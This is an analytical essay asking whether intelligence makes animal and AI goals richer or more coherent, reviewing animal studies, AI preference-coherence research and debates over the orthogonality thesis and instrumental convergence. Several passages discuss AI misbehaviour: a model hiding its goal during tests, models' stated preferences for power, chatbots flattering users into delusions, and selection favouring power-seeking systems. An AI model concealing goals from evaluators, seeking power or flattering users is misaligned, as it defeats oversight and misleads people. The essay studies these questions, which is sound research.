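The behaviour of piping plovers suggests that parental care can produce a strong motive even in a bird that few people would consider as intelligent as a crow or parrot. When a predator comes near the nest, a parent may drag its wing as if injured and lead the predator away. Veit describes experiments in which the ethologist Carolyn Ristau had people walk towards nests. When the person didn't follow the display, the plover stopped and approached again in more than half of cases, and displayed more intensely in almost a third. When the person did follow, the plover never came back towards them. This flexibility suggests that the bird wants to lead the intruder away rather than just performing a reflex.

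Veit is trying to explain consciousness, not how many motives an animal has. The common-cause explanation as a whole is hard to test because cause and effect may run both ways. A large brain may help an animal live longer, and may also need a long childhood to develop. One test would be a phylogenetic regression of play or helping on brain size, controlling for lifespan, parental care and group size. If brain size then no longer predicted the behaviour, that would favour a common cause.

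### How the theories fit the guppy and helping results

None of these writers made predictions about the guppy experiments or the tests of helping, but their theories suggest some.

| Theory | What a larger brain alone should change | Which animals should help others most |
|---|---|---|
| Heylighen | Finer judgement of danger and opportunity | Those whose ancestors gained by helping |
| Sterelny | More flexible choice between wants | No clear prediction |
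| Stanovich, Yudkowsky | Better ways to get existing rewards | Those whose ancestors gained by helping |
| Levin and colleagues | Goals that reach further | The most intelligent |
| Byrnes | Better ways to satisfy existing drives | Those with the right innate drives |
| Common cause | Little, if the way of life stays the same | Those that share the care of their young |

In the guppy experiments, larger brains made the fish calmer and more cautious but produced no detectable new goals. This result fits every theory on which intelligence mainly helps animals pursue goals they already have. It also fits the common-cause explanation, because the researchers changed the fish's brains but not their way of life. The experiments therefore cannot show which of these theories is right. They also don't test Levin's theory, because nobody measured how far ahead the fish could plan.

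The helping experiments are more informative. Marmosets have much smaller brains than chimpanzees but fed their companions far more readily, which counts against a close link between intelligence and care. Doctor and colleagues could reply that chimpanzees care about a wider range of events, even if they rarely give food away. But care in that sense would not imply generosity, and an agent with very large goals could still be unkind.

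The common-cause explanation, that shared care produces both helping and large brains, accounts for the marmosets' helping but not for their brains, which are small for primates. Shared care seems able to produce the motive to help without a large brain, as Isler and van Schaik's exception for primates would also suggest. The simplest reading is that natural selection adds a motive where it is useful for an animal's way of life, whether or not the animal is clever.

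That reading works less well for customs such as wearing grass in the ear, which have no known benefit that natural selection could favour. Learned wants explain them better. A chimpanzee that enjoys being with a grass-wearing companion may come to value the grass as well, much as Papineau's animal comes to value a landmark. Intelligence could add motives this way by giving animals more to notice and copy.

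## Rankings by experts and measurements on AI models

If learning and copying keep adding motives, an intelligent animal may struggle to act as if it had one consistent set of goals. AI researchers have studied this problem more than biologists, because many worry about a machine that very consistently pursues a single unwanted goal. Their evidence comes from people's rankings of animals, organisations and AI models, and from tests of how consistent the models' answers and choices are.

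### Many goals can be coherent

A coherent agent pursues a consistent set of goals, but that set can be large. Someone who loves singing, chess and friends, and gives each an evening a week, pursues rich goals coherently. It is also possible to pursue a single goal badly, for example by trying only to save money but repeatedly moving it between two banks that charge for every transfer.

Economists describe consistent preferences with a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the agent values it. Richness is about how many kinds of thing add to the score, and coherence is about whether the agent's choices fit a single set of scores. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can fit, because A would have to score higher than itself. Such an agent might pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at the start.

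The two are still related. An agent with many motives has more ways for them to conflict, and an observer who can't see its reasons may mistake variety for inconsistency.

### A survey of 60 entities

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein surveyed 14 people to test the idea that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, restates the design. One person listed well-known machine-learning models, another listed non-human organisms, a third listed well-known humans, and a fourth listed institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, including the one who listed the organisms, then ranked all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

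The first group answered "How intelligent is this entity?", with instructions to judge its capability, not how effectively it used its intelligence. The coherence question had three versions: how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well the behaviour fitted "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The raters did not know the hypothesis, and nobody ranked both intelligence and coherence.

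On average, the more intelligent one group judged a living creature to be, the less coherent the other group judged it to be. The same was true of AI models and organisations.

The result for organisations may partly reflect how they were chosen. An organisation can become famous by being clever or by pursuing one aim with great discipline, and few people would think of one that did neither. Among famous organisations, the clever ones could therefore seem less coherent even if cleverness and coherence were unrelated in general. This explanation works less well for animals.

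Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. The volunteers were all acquaintances who had a PhD or were studying for one, and most had research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may understand fewer of a crow's reasons for acting than a sea anemone's, which would make the crow look less coherent even if it wasn't.

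The wording adds to this problem. A very short list of goals describes an anemone well, so an anemone rates well under the first phrasing. A crow that stores food, plays and learns to like new things rates badly, even though it may not undermine itself at all. The raters may therefore have thought that clever animals had richer goals, not that they pursued their goals less consistently. Either way, the ranking is evidence about the opinions of a few scientists rather than about the animals themselves.

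Sohl-Dickstein proposed that future research measure incoherence as the share of a scarce resource, such as time or food, that an animal spends on activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction. That would make the confusion part of the measure, because a kea that played for an hour a day would count as less coherent just for playing, even if it never went hungry. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that researchers would have to decide how to count play.

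More intelligent agents may achieve more even if they are less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. A very able agent could therefore waste half its ability and still achieve more than a weaker agent that wasted little, just as the invented species B took more than species A despite its smaller share of effort. Similarly, people can kill amoebas with bleach even if amoebas are more coherent than people.

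### Scattered errors in AI models

Hägele and colleagues wanted a measurement that did not depend on opinion. They gave AI models the same question or task at least 30 times and checked whether each model went wrong in the same way every time. Their method uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means all its error comes from variance.

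Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, and a small and a large model each answer twice.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 12 and 16 | 9 and 12 |
| Bias² | 16 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 4 | 2.25 |
| Error | 20 | 2.5 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 90% |

The large model's answers are closer to the truth and closer to each other, but its error-incoherence is much higher because its bias has shrunk more than its variance.

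The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that, on every kind of task, errors were more scattered when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same science question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate. But allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models, perhaps by giving them more chances to correct mistakes.

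Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but error-incoherence in Llama 3 models did not rise on the hardest questions.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

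Averaging several answers reduces the scatter. In the example above, averaging nine independent answers from the large model would cut its variance from 2.25 to 0.25 and its error-incoherence from 90% to 50%. Averaging is less useful for an agent acting in the world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objects that the measure cannot support this conclusion, because a model with tiny but scattered errors would count as almost completely incoherent and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The critique also argues that the small models in the imitation experiment missed the target because they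 lacked ability, not because they had a different aim.

In the discussion that followed, another participant pointed out that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player has to be unpredictable but can still have a consistent wish to win.

One of the paper's authors replied in the same discussion that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for AI safety. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the ICLR conference programme says that models become more incoherent as they reason for longer, while the revised paper says that their failures become more incoherent. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues also call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

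A partial defence is that a capable model with the wrong goal should usually know the best way to reach it, and so should fail in much the same way each time. Scattered failures would then be some evidence against a consistent wrong goal. But a model that hid its goal during tests would give the expected answers and add nothing to the measured error. The method also needs a known correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals. It is even less informative about how rich a model's goals are, because a model can give several different answers to the same chemistry question without having several goals.

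### Consistent preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences more directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these states and asked which one each model preferred. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

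A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. These results are compatible with the hot mess idea, although they seem to contradict it, because the two studies measured different things. A model can rank outcomes consistently and still make scattered mistakes in a long software repair.

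The study also has some bearing on acquisitiveness in AI models. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and compared those scores with the models' preferences. The correlation was moderately positive for non-coercive power and did not change with capability. More capable models were generally more averse to coercive power. These are stated preferences, though, which are a different kind of evidence from AI agents gaining access or resources during tasks.

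Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose tasks and then start work on them. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, or creative, such as writing metaphors. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. More capable models also had stronger preferences with fewer cycles, as in the earlier study.

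This result shows that more capable models distinguish more sharply between tasks. It is the closest any of these studies comes to showing richer goals in more capable AI, but it doesn't show that these models value more kinds of thing. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

Two other studies support the view that models' preferences are fairly orderly. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes research by Ren and colleagues in which larger models seemed to have more coherent preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' economic choices largely met the conditions for a stable utility function.

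### Why later tests disagree

A utility function may fit a fixed list of choices but fail on new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by rewriting statements from the 2025 study in seven versions, each more desirable than the last. They compared every version with the same set of other statements. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so it should choose each version at least as often as the one before.

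The table gives the percentage of seven-step sequences without any fall for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model was the most consistent, and reasoning helped all three. The test is strict, because a sequence fails if the rate dips even slightly at any step. But seven different rates in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 times, so even the lowest figure is far above chance. Three versions of one model are too few to show that size has no effect in general. The benefit of reasoning fits the earlier finding that more reasoning slightly reduced the scatter in models' errors.

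Averaging can also make preferences look more orderly than they are. Suppose a model chooses A over B 95% of the time when A comes first and 15% of the time when A comes second. The average is 55%, which looks like a mild preference for A, although the model mostly chooses whatever comes first.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) tested five models by having them choose the worse of two moral violations. A single ranking fitted 36 of 60 sets of choices when the model had to follow it more than half the time on each pair, but only eight sets when the threshold was 90%. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

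Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged all their results, four of the five models seemed to have a stable moral ranking. For three of these models, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, which may have produced some of the consistency they found. But averaging alone does not explain why consistency rose with model size. The moral test also used models with reasoning switched off, which may have made them less consistent.

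Several consistent rankings can also combine into an inconsistent one. If a model is equally likely to use the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then over many choices it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A two-thirds of the time each, which forms a cycle.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices of seven models better than a single ranking did. Predicting some models' answers about which American city has more people also took several rankings, though that question has one right answer. So even if several rankings best predict a model's apparently incoherent preferences, the model may not have several sets of values, let alone richer goals.

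It is also unclear whether these preferences are motives. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models' choices and correctly predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition in which winning would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or low.

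Blind AI judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. The models could evidently work harder, but they did not do so for the outcomes they said they preferred. The one case where outcomes mattered was that models wrote worse texts when winning would support a harmful cause.

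A model's consistent answer to a question about outcomes therefore isn't enough to establish a motive. The animal experiments provide better evidence of motive, because a chimpanzee that pulls a rope to get pineapple is at least trying to get it.

### How this bears on the evidence from animals

None of these studies measured acquisitiveness in animals, and only the survey included animals. The comparisons within a family of AI models are a little like the guppy experiments, because the models differ in size but have similar designs and training. They show that more capable models can have more consistent preferences on one test and more scattered errors on another. If the same is true of animals, a more intelligent species could have more consistent preferences but be less reliable at getting what it prefers.

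AI models learn from text that people wrote, and companies then train them to behave in particular ways. A larger model may have more consistent preferences because it has learned human preferences more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different models became more alike as the models grew more capable, and suggested overlapping training data as a cause. The models are therefore not independent evidence, just as closely related species are not.

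Biologists could test coherence in animals without relying on opinions. Wasson and colleagues cite experiments in which the choices of humans and other animals formed consistent rankings. A researcher could offer crows and other birds pairs of options that included different foods, a toy and time with a companion, then count how often a bird's choices formed a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. To measure the richness of a bird's goals separately, the researcher could count the things besides food that it would give up food to get. With enough species, a phylogenetic regression could show whether either measure changed with brain size.

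## What the evidence implies for the orthogonality thesis

If such a regression found that animals with larger brains have richer goals, many people would take this as evidence against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Whether they would be right depends on which claim they mean, because writers use the name for at least three.

### Possibility, difficulty and independence

The possibility claim, which is the weakest, holds that for almost any level of intelligence and almost any final goal, a mind with both could exist. *Orthogonality*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for this claim with the example of tiny titanium cubes. A person could work out how to make huge numbers of cubes if selling them was the only way to feed a family. Another mind could use the same reasoning to make cubes simply because it wanted them. That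 mind might get top marks in an ethics exam and still choose each action by how many cubes would result.

The no-extra-difficulty claim is stronger. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* puts it as "the agent is as tractable as the goal". If people could find good ways to make paperclips when aliens paid them to, then a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them. It would not need a blind spot about paperclips being pointless. Some goals are impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but wanting them adds no further difficulty. Yudkowsky means this as a claim that evidence could refute. It would be false if, for example, minds could reliably keep only kind goals.

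The independence claim is that, among minds that actually arise, intelligence gives no information about goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this reading of the orthogonality thesis to its name, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". The essay's author ran two polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The polls are tiny, and a comment on the second may have influenced the votes, but they suggest that people who use the term do not agree on its meaning.

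Bostrom does not make the independence claim. He says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values, so he expects some goals to be more common than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a similarly modest version of the thesis, in which training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals".

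A trend linking intelligence to goals in animals would be direct evidence against independence, at least among animals. It could not refute the possibility claim, because the absence of a clever animal with a single goal does not show that no such mind could exist. It would be weak evidence against the no-extra-difficulty claim, because if natural selection has often produced clever animals but never a single-minded one, such minds may be hard to make. But if animals had many separate rewards before any of them could plan, as Yudkowsky thinks, there may never have been an opportunity for a single-minded planner to evolve from scratch.

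### Minds too simple for complex goals

Bostrom makes an exception for minds too simple to hold complex motives, so some trend between intelligence and goals is likely even if the thesis is true. *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2015) makes this exception its main point, arguing that the range of possible goals widens as intelligence increases because simple minds can have only simple goals, while complex minds can have simple or complex ones. A commenter on *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong's defence of the thesis, suggested a version that allows for this: if an agent with a certain goal is possible, so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal.

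Suppose there are four levels of intelligence and four levels of goal complexity, and a mind can hold any goal up to its own level. If every goal a mind can hold is equally likely, the average complexity is 1 at the lowest level of intelligence, then 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Average complexity rises with intelligence even though nothing pushes intelligent minds towards complex goals, and a quarter of the most intelligent minds have the simplest goal.

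Bostrom's version would therefore predict an upward trend in the average. Finding no intelligent animals with simple goals would be more surprising. In the example, the chance that ten species at the top level would all lack the simplest goal is about 6%. But if the ten species count as only three independent cases because of shared ancestry, the chance rises to 42%. Researchers would need many separate lineages of intelligent animals to show that the absence wasn't due to chance, and there are few.

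Complex goals also differ from rich ones. Proving a hard theorem is a single complex goal, while wanting food, warmth and company is three fairly simple ones. Bostrom's exception for complex goals plausibly covers rich ones too, because a long list of motives also takes memory. But even wasps play, so memory may limit richness only in very simple animals.

### Whether a mind needs values to find what is relevant

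Heylighen argues that intelligence and values cannot vary independently because an intelligent mind needs values to know what to think about. In chess, about 30 possible moves per turn over about 60 turns give roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside a game, there is no limit to what could happen next. Researchers call the difficulty of deciding which possibilities to consider the frame problem.

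Animals avoid getting lost among possibilities because their values filter what they notice. An animal's eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the background. Its reaction to a foul smell is both a dislike and a prediction of illness. Heylighen argues that knowledge and values evolved together for the same purpose. He concludes that a mind with one overriding goal and an otherwise neutral intelligence would get lost among possibilities, and that to cope with the real world, a mind needs many values that hold one another in check.

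DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and a reward only for the result of each game. By playing against itself, AlphaZero learned which positions were promising and which moves were worth examining, and it became far stronger than any human. It needed values to guide its attention, as Heylighen says, but it valued a strong position only as a means to winning. Similarly, a paperclip maker could care about the weather, the price of steel and its neighbours' moods only as a means to making paperclips. Heylighen's argument shows that an intelligent mind has to care about many things in some way, but not that it has to want them for their own sake or that they have to be things humans want.

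Heylighen could fairly answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and that a filter learned there would be useless elsewhere. But the combinatorial explosion is as bad for a mind that wants to protect all sentient life as for one that wants paperclips. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mathematical descriptions of ideal agents, which work for any goal but would need impossible amounts of computing power. Someone who rejects the orthogonality thesis has to explain why an efficient version of such an agent could exist for kind goals but not for paperclips.

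A better argument for Heylighen's view is based on how efficient systems learn. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on LessWrong, first describes a planner with separate parts for predicting what will happen, scoring the outcomes and searching for the best plan. Replacing the part that scores outcomes could change the planner's goal without changing its intelligence. But planning every step from scratch takes a lot of computing. Many systems instead learn directly which actions tend to be rewarded, and some never learn facts irrelevant to their reward. Their knowledge is then hard to separate from their goals, and a system trained for one goal may be useless for another.

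This entanglement makes it hard to change a mind's goal after training, but not to train it for an unusual goal in the first place. A robot that had spent its life making paperclips would know a lot about wire and little about music. Its intelligence would involve many values, all of them serving paperclip production. Entanglement does make rich goals more likely, because a system that learns to value a useful means directly may keep seeking it after it stops helping, as Papineau's animal keeps seeking a landmark. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence and goals are independent in real minds, and perhaps to doubt that a capable mind could easily keep just one final goal.

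Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) raised a related objection, asking why an AI that can see what is relevant to its plans wouldn't also see that it should reconsider its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that it could reconsider them but would need some standard by which to choose. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it will judge other goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and will usually keep the goal it has.

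A paperclip maker would change its goal in special cases. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that demands it devote itself to preserving ecosystems. The stronger AI promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees, and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The paperclip maker would give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Häggström leaves open whether objective moral truths, if they exist, could make a mind change its goals in other cases. The reply also assumes a mind that has one clear standard and uses it consistently, which Heylighen doubts.

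Heylighen also argues that the thesis does not apply to language models. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn it, because that is what people write. He thinks a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh, for the same reason. These predictions may hold for many models, but a model that learned from different text, or received different rewards, could be just as intelligent and answer differently.

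Heylighen's own account of training supports this reply. He says developers have to teach models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and users can sometimes get round the refusals. If knowledge and good values always came together, developers would not have to add the refusals separately. He also reports that chatbots have encouraged people's delusions, and attributes this to models being selected to please users. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the same behaviour as evidence that a model can understand something without caring about it.

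### Selection for goals that support intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, makes a different case against the independence of intelligence and goals. It accepts that a brilliant mind devoted to making paperclips could exist, but argues that such a mind would be unlikely to end up in charge in competition with other real minds.

The argument is that some goals become harder to keep as a mind learns. "Paperclip" is a human idea about bent wire, so a mind that came to think of the world in terms of fundamental physics would have to keep using computing power to translate the idea into its new concepts. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that valued intelligence and freedom of action for their own sake would have neither disadvantage and should win a long enough contest. Intelligence and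 freedom of action, which began as means to other goals, would then have become goals in themselves. The author offers humans as weak evidence, since an urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

How much this matters depends on how much translation slows growth, which nobody has measured. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maker would do scientific research whenever research would lead to more paperclips, so it would not fall behind a more curious rival. Suppose it nevertheless loses 1% of its growth to translation, so that its resources grow by 9.9% a year while a rival's grow by 10%. If they start level, the rival will take about 760 years to have twice as much. A head start of a few years would matter more than this loss for a very long time. If translation halved the paperclip maker's growth, the same gap would open in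 about 15 years.

It is also unclear how often new concepts change goals. Learning quantum mechanics changes how students understand solid objects, but it seldom changes their taste in music. People who stop believing in God, however, sometimes change what they want from life. The difference may be whether the goal depended on the belief that changed.

Competition is a further condition, and it may not hold. Miller and colleagues compare three situations. An AI far more powerful than anything around it has no need to change its goals. One with a few strong rivals may change them somewhat, for example to make its promises believable. If many equally powerful AIs are barely surviving, each may give up nearly all of its original goal, and they could all end up wanting almost the same thing. The selection essay treats a single dominant AI as the strongest objection, but answers that it would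 still need intelligence to repair itself and watch for threats. However, it could stay intelligent for those purposes and still keep its original goal.

Natural selection does not reliably favour intelligence either. In a comment on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, one reader noted that ants thrive because they are well suited to their surroundings, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying AIs might defeat a few clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and people could alter the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

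Even if the argument is right, it does not predict the trend some writers see in animals. If minds all came to want more intelligence and more options, their goals would be more alike and perhaps less rich. They would also have little reason to be less acquisitive, because computing power takes energy and materials.

### Animals as a sample of possible minds

A trend in animals might also reveal little about minds in general, because animals are an unusual sample. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains would look almost identical, and among all possible minds they are close neighbours. Including other animals widens the sample only a little. Every animal descends from ancestors that had to find food, avoid injury and reproduce, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

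More species would only partly solve the problem. Apes, crows and octopuses probably became clever separately, so finding rich goals in all of them would be much better evidence than finding them in apes alone. But natural selection shaped them all. Powered flight also evolved separately, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and all of them flapped their wings. A biologist in 1850 could have concluded from these four independent cases that powered flight requires flapping. Aeroplanes need lift, as flying animals do, but they don't flap. Whether a pattern in animals extends to machines depends on why the pattern exists, and counting cases can't establish that.

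The sampling objection has limits too. Yudkowsky imagines mind designs that each take a million bits to describe. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 such designs, so a claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be false. He admits that this argument would work equally well for any property. The argument supports the possibility claim, but it does not show which minds people will build, since nobody picks designs at random.

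The shared origin of animal minds can support either side of the debate, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out. Perhaps minds with another origin would have very different goals. Or perhaps something like evolution is the only practical way to make a general intelligence, and any mind it produces will resemble an animal's. The essay adds that there is reason to expect intelligence and human-friendly goals to go together in AI, because nearly all developers want them to.

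Language models complicate the objection further because they learn from human writing, and so may be much closer to human minds than a design picked at random would be. If so, human goals could be a fair guide to theirs. But the similarity would come from copying people, so it would not show that intelligence itself makes goals richer.

### How far a trend should change anyone's mind

An invented example shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose someone considers two explanations for a trend in animals:

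- Intelligence enriches goals in any mind.
- The evolution of social animals produced both intelligence and rich goals, through long lives, parental care and group living.

Before looking at the evidence, this person gives the first explanation a probability of 20% and the second 80%. If the first is true, there is a 0.8 chance that researchers will find the trend in animals. If the second is true, the chance is 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives the new probability of the first explanation after researchers find the trend:

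(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 ÷ 0.64 = 25%

Belief in the first explanation rises by only five percentage points because both explanations predict the trend. It would rise no further even if we were certain that the trend exists.

The real evidence is less certain, since the link between brain size and play appears across orders of mammals but mostly disappears among close relatives. If researchers established that no trend exists, belief in the first explanation would fall to 11%. Someone who thought the trend was as likely to exist as not should give the first explanation a probability of about 18%, halfway between 11% and 25%. That is lower than the starting point because the two explanations together implied a 64% chance of the trend, rather than 50%.

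Evidence would change the belief more if one explanation predicted it much more strongly than the other. The table starts from 25% each time, and its probabilities are also invented.

| New finding | Chance if intelligence enriches any mind | Chance if social evolution produced both | New belief in the first explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend is just as strong among solitary animals | 0.7 | 0.2 | 54% |
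| The trend disappears after allowing for lifespan, parental care and group size | 0.2 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Fish bred for larger brains acquire a new motive | 0.4 | 0.1 | 57% |
| Larger AI systems, trained without human text on a single reward, acquire extra final goals | 0.6 | 0.05 | 80% |

Octopuses are weak evidence of the first kind, because they play although most live alone and die within a few years. The guppy experiments found no new motive, but they hardly tested for one. If that result had a 90% chance under the first explanation and a 95% chance under the second, it would lower the probability of the first from 25% to 24%.

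The AI experiment would be the most informative because its subjects would have no parents, companions or evolutionary past. Researchers could train small and large systems from scratch, stop the reward, and see what each system still sought. They would have to check that any extra goals were not just habits that had once earned the reward. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* describes a similar test, and says that it would count against its view if more capable models kept exactly the goals they were trained on while their understanding of the world changed.

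Confidence in the first explanation has different implications depending on how strictly one reads it. If intelligence enriches goals in every possible mind, then a brilliant mind that wants only paperclips can't exist, and even the possibility claim is false. If intelligence only tends to enrich goals, the possibility claim can still be true, but the independence claim is false. Nothing in the evidence from animals supports the stricter reading.

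### Rich goals need not be kind

A mind with many interests may sound safer than one obsessed with paperclips, which is why some people hope that intelligence brings richer goals, but none of those interests need involve the welfare of people. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that current training methods tend to produce preferences that are complicated, strange and unintended. On that view, AI systems will probably have rich goals, and this is part of the danger.

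One argument for hope is that kindness to humans would take few of an AI's resources. The same page has a dialogue between two intelligent birds that think a proper nest must contain a prime number of stones. One bird suggests that rich aliens would surely spare a tiny part of their wealth to build correct nests. The other replies that the aliens would not care about correct nests at all, even as a low priority. By the same reasoning, an AI's having many goals would help us only if kindness to humans were one of them.

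A mind with more goals does have more chances to care about people. If each motive had an independent 1% chance of being concern for people, a mind with ten motives would have about a 10% chance of at least one such motive, and a mind with 100 would have about a 63% chance. But its other motives could still outweigh that concern. A new interest in people might also not benefit them, just as the capuchins' interest in infant howler monkeys did not benefit the infants.

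## What the evidence implies for instrumental convergence

A mind that didn't care about people might still leave them alone if it had no use for their possessions. Bostrom and Omohundro expect such a mind to have many uses for them, because resources and survival help with almost any goal. Several writers reply that the desire for power comes from natural selection, so a machine, which did not evolve, need not have it.

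### Power-seeking as a product of evolution

In their Scientific American article, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They argue that natural selection gave even the simplest animals an instinct to survive, and that intelligence evolved because it served that instinct. AI never evolved that way, so people can build intelligence without the instinct. They give orangutans and female Asian elephants as examples of intelligent animals that show little dominance, and suggest that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

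These examples are weaker than they look, because male orangutans can injure one another badly and female elephants compete more where food is concentrated. But the argument doesn't depend on them. Ants have tiny brains but fight enormous wars, and how dominant people are is only slightly related to their mental ability. There is good reason to think that intelligence alone does not create a drive to dominate.

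In a video for Big Think, Pinker similarly argues that people who expect clever machines to want power are projecting an "alpha male's psychology" onto intelligence. He gives women as an example of a highly advanced form of intelligence that tends not to want to conquer or kill everyone.

Pinker's joke about women has a serious point, since a single intelligent group without megalomania is enough to show that intelligence doesn't always bring megalomania. But women who have no wish to rule anyone still look for work, savings and a safe place to live, because these help them do other things. Instrumental convergence is about such means to other goals, whereas Pinker's example is about what people want for its own sake.

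### AI as a domestic animal

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks agrees that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, but argues that AI systems are also subject to natural selection. It requires only that individuals differ, that they pass on their differences, and that some leave more copies than others. AI systems differ, new versions inherit features from old ones, and companies keep the versions that do well. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour selfish, power-seeking systems.

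In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Yet most dogs are friendly, because people decide which ones breed and often kill those that attack humans. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection produces selfishness mainly when no intelligent breeder chooses the traits. So far people have chosen which AI systems to develop, copy and release, and they mostly want obedient ones.

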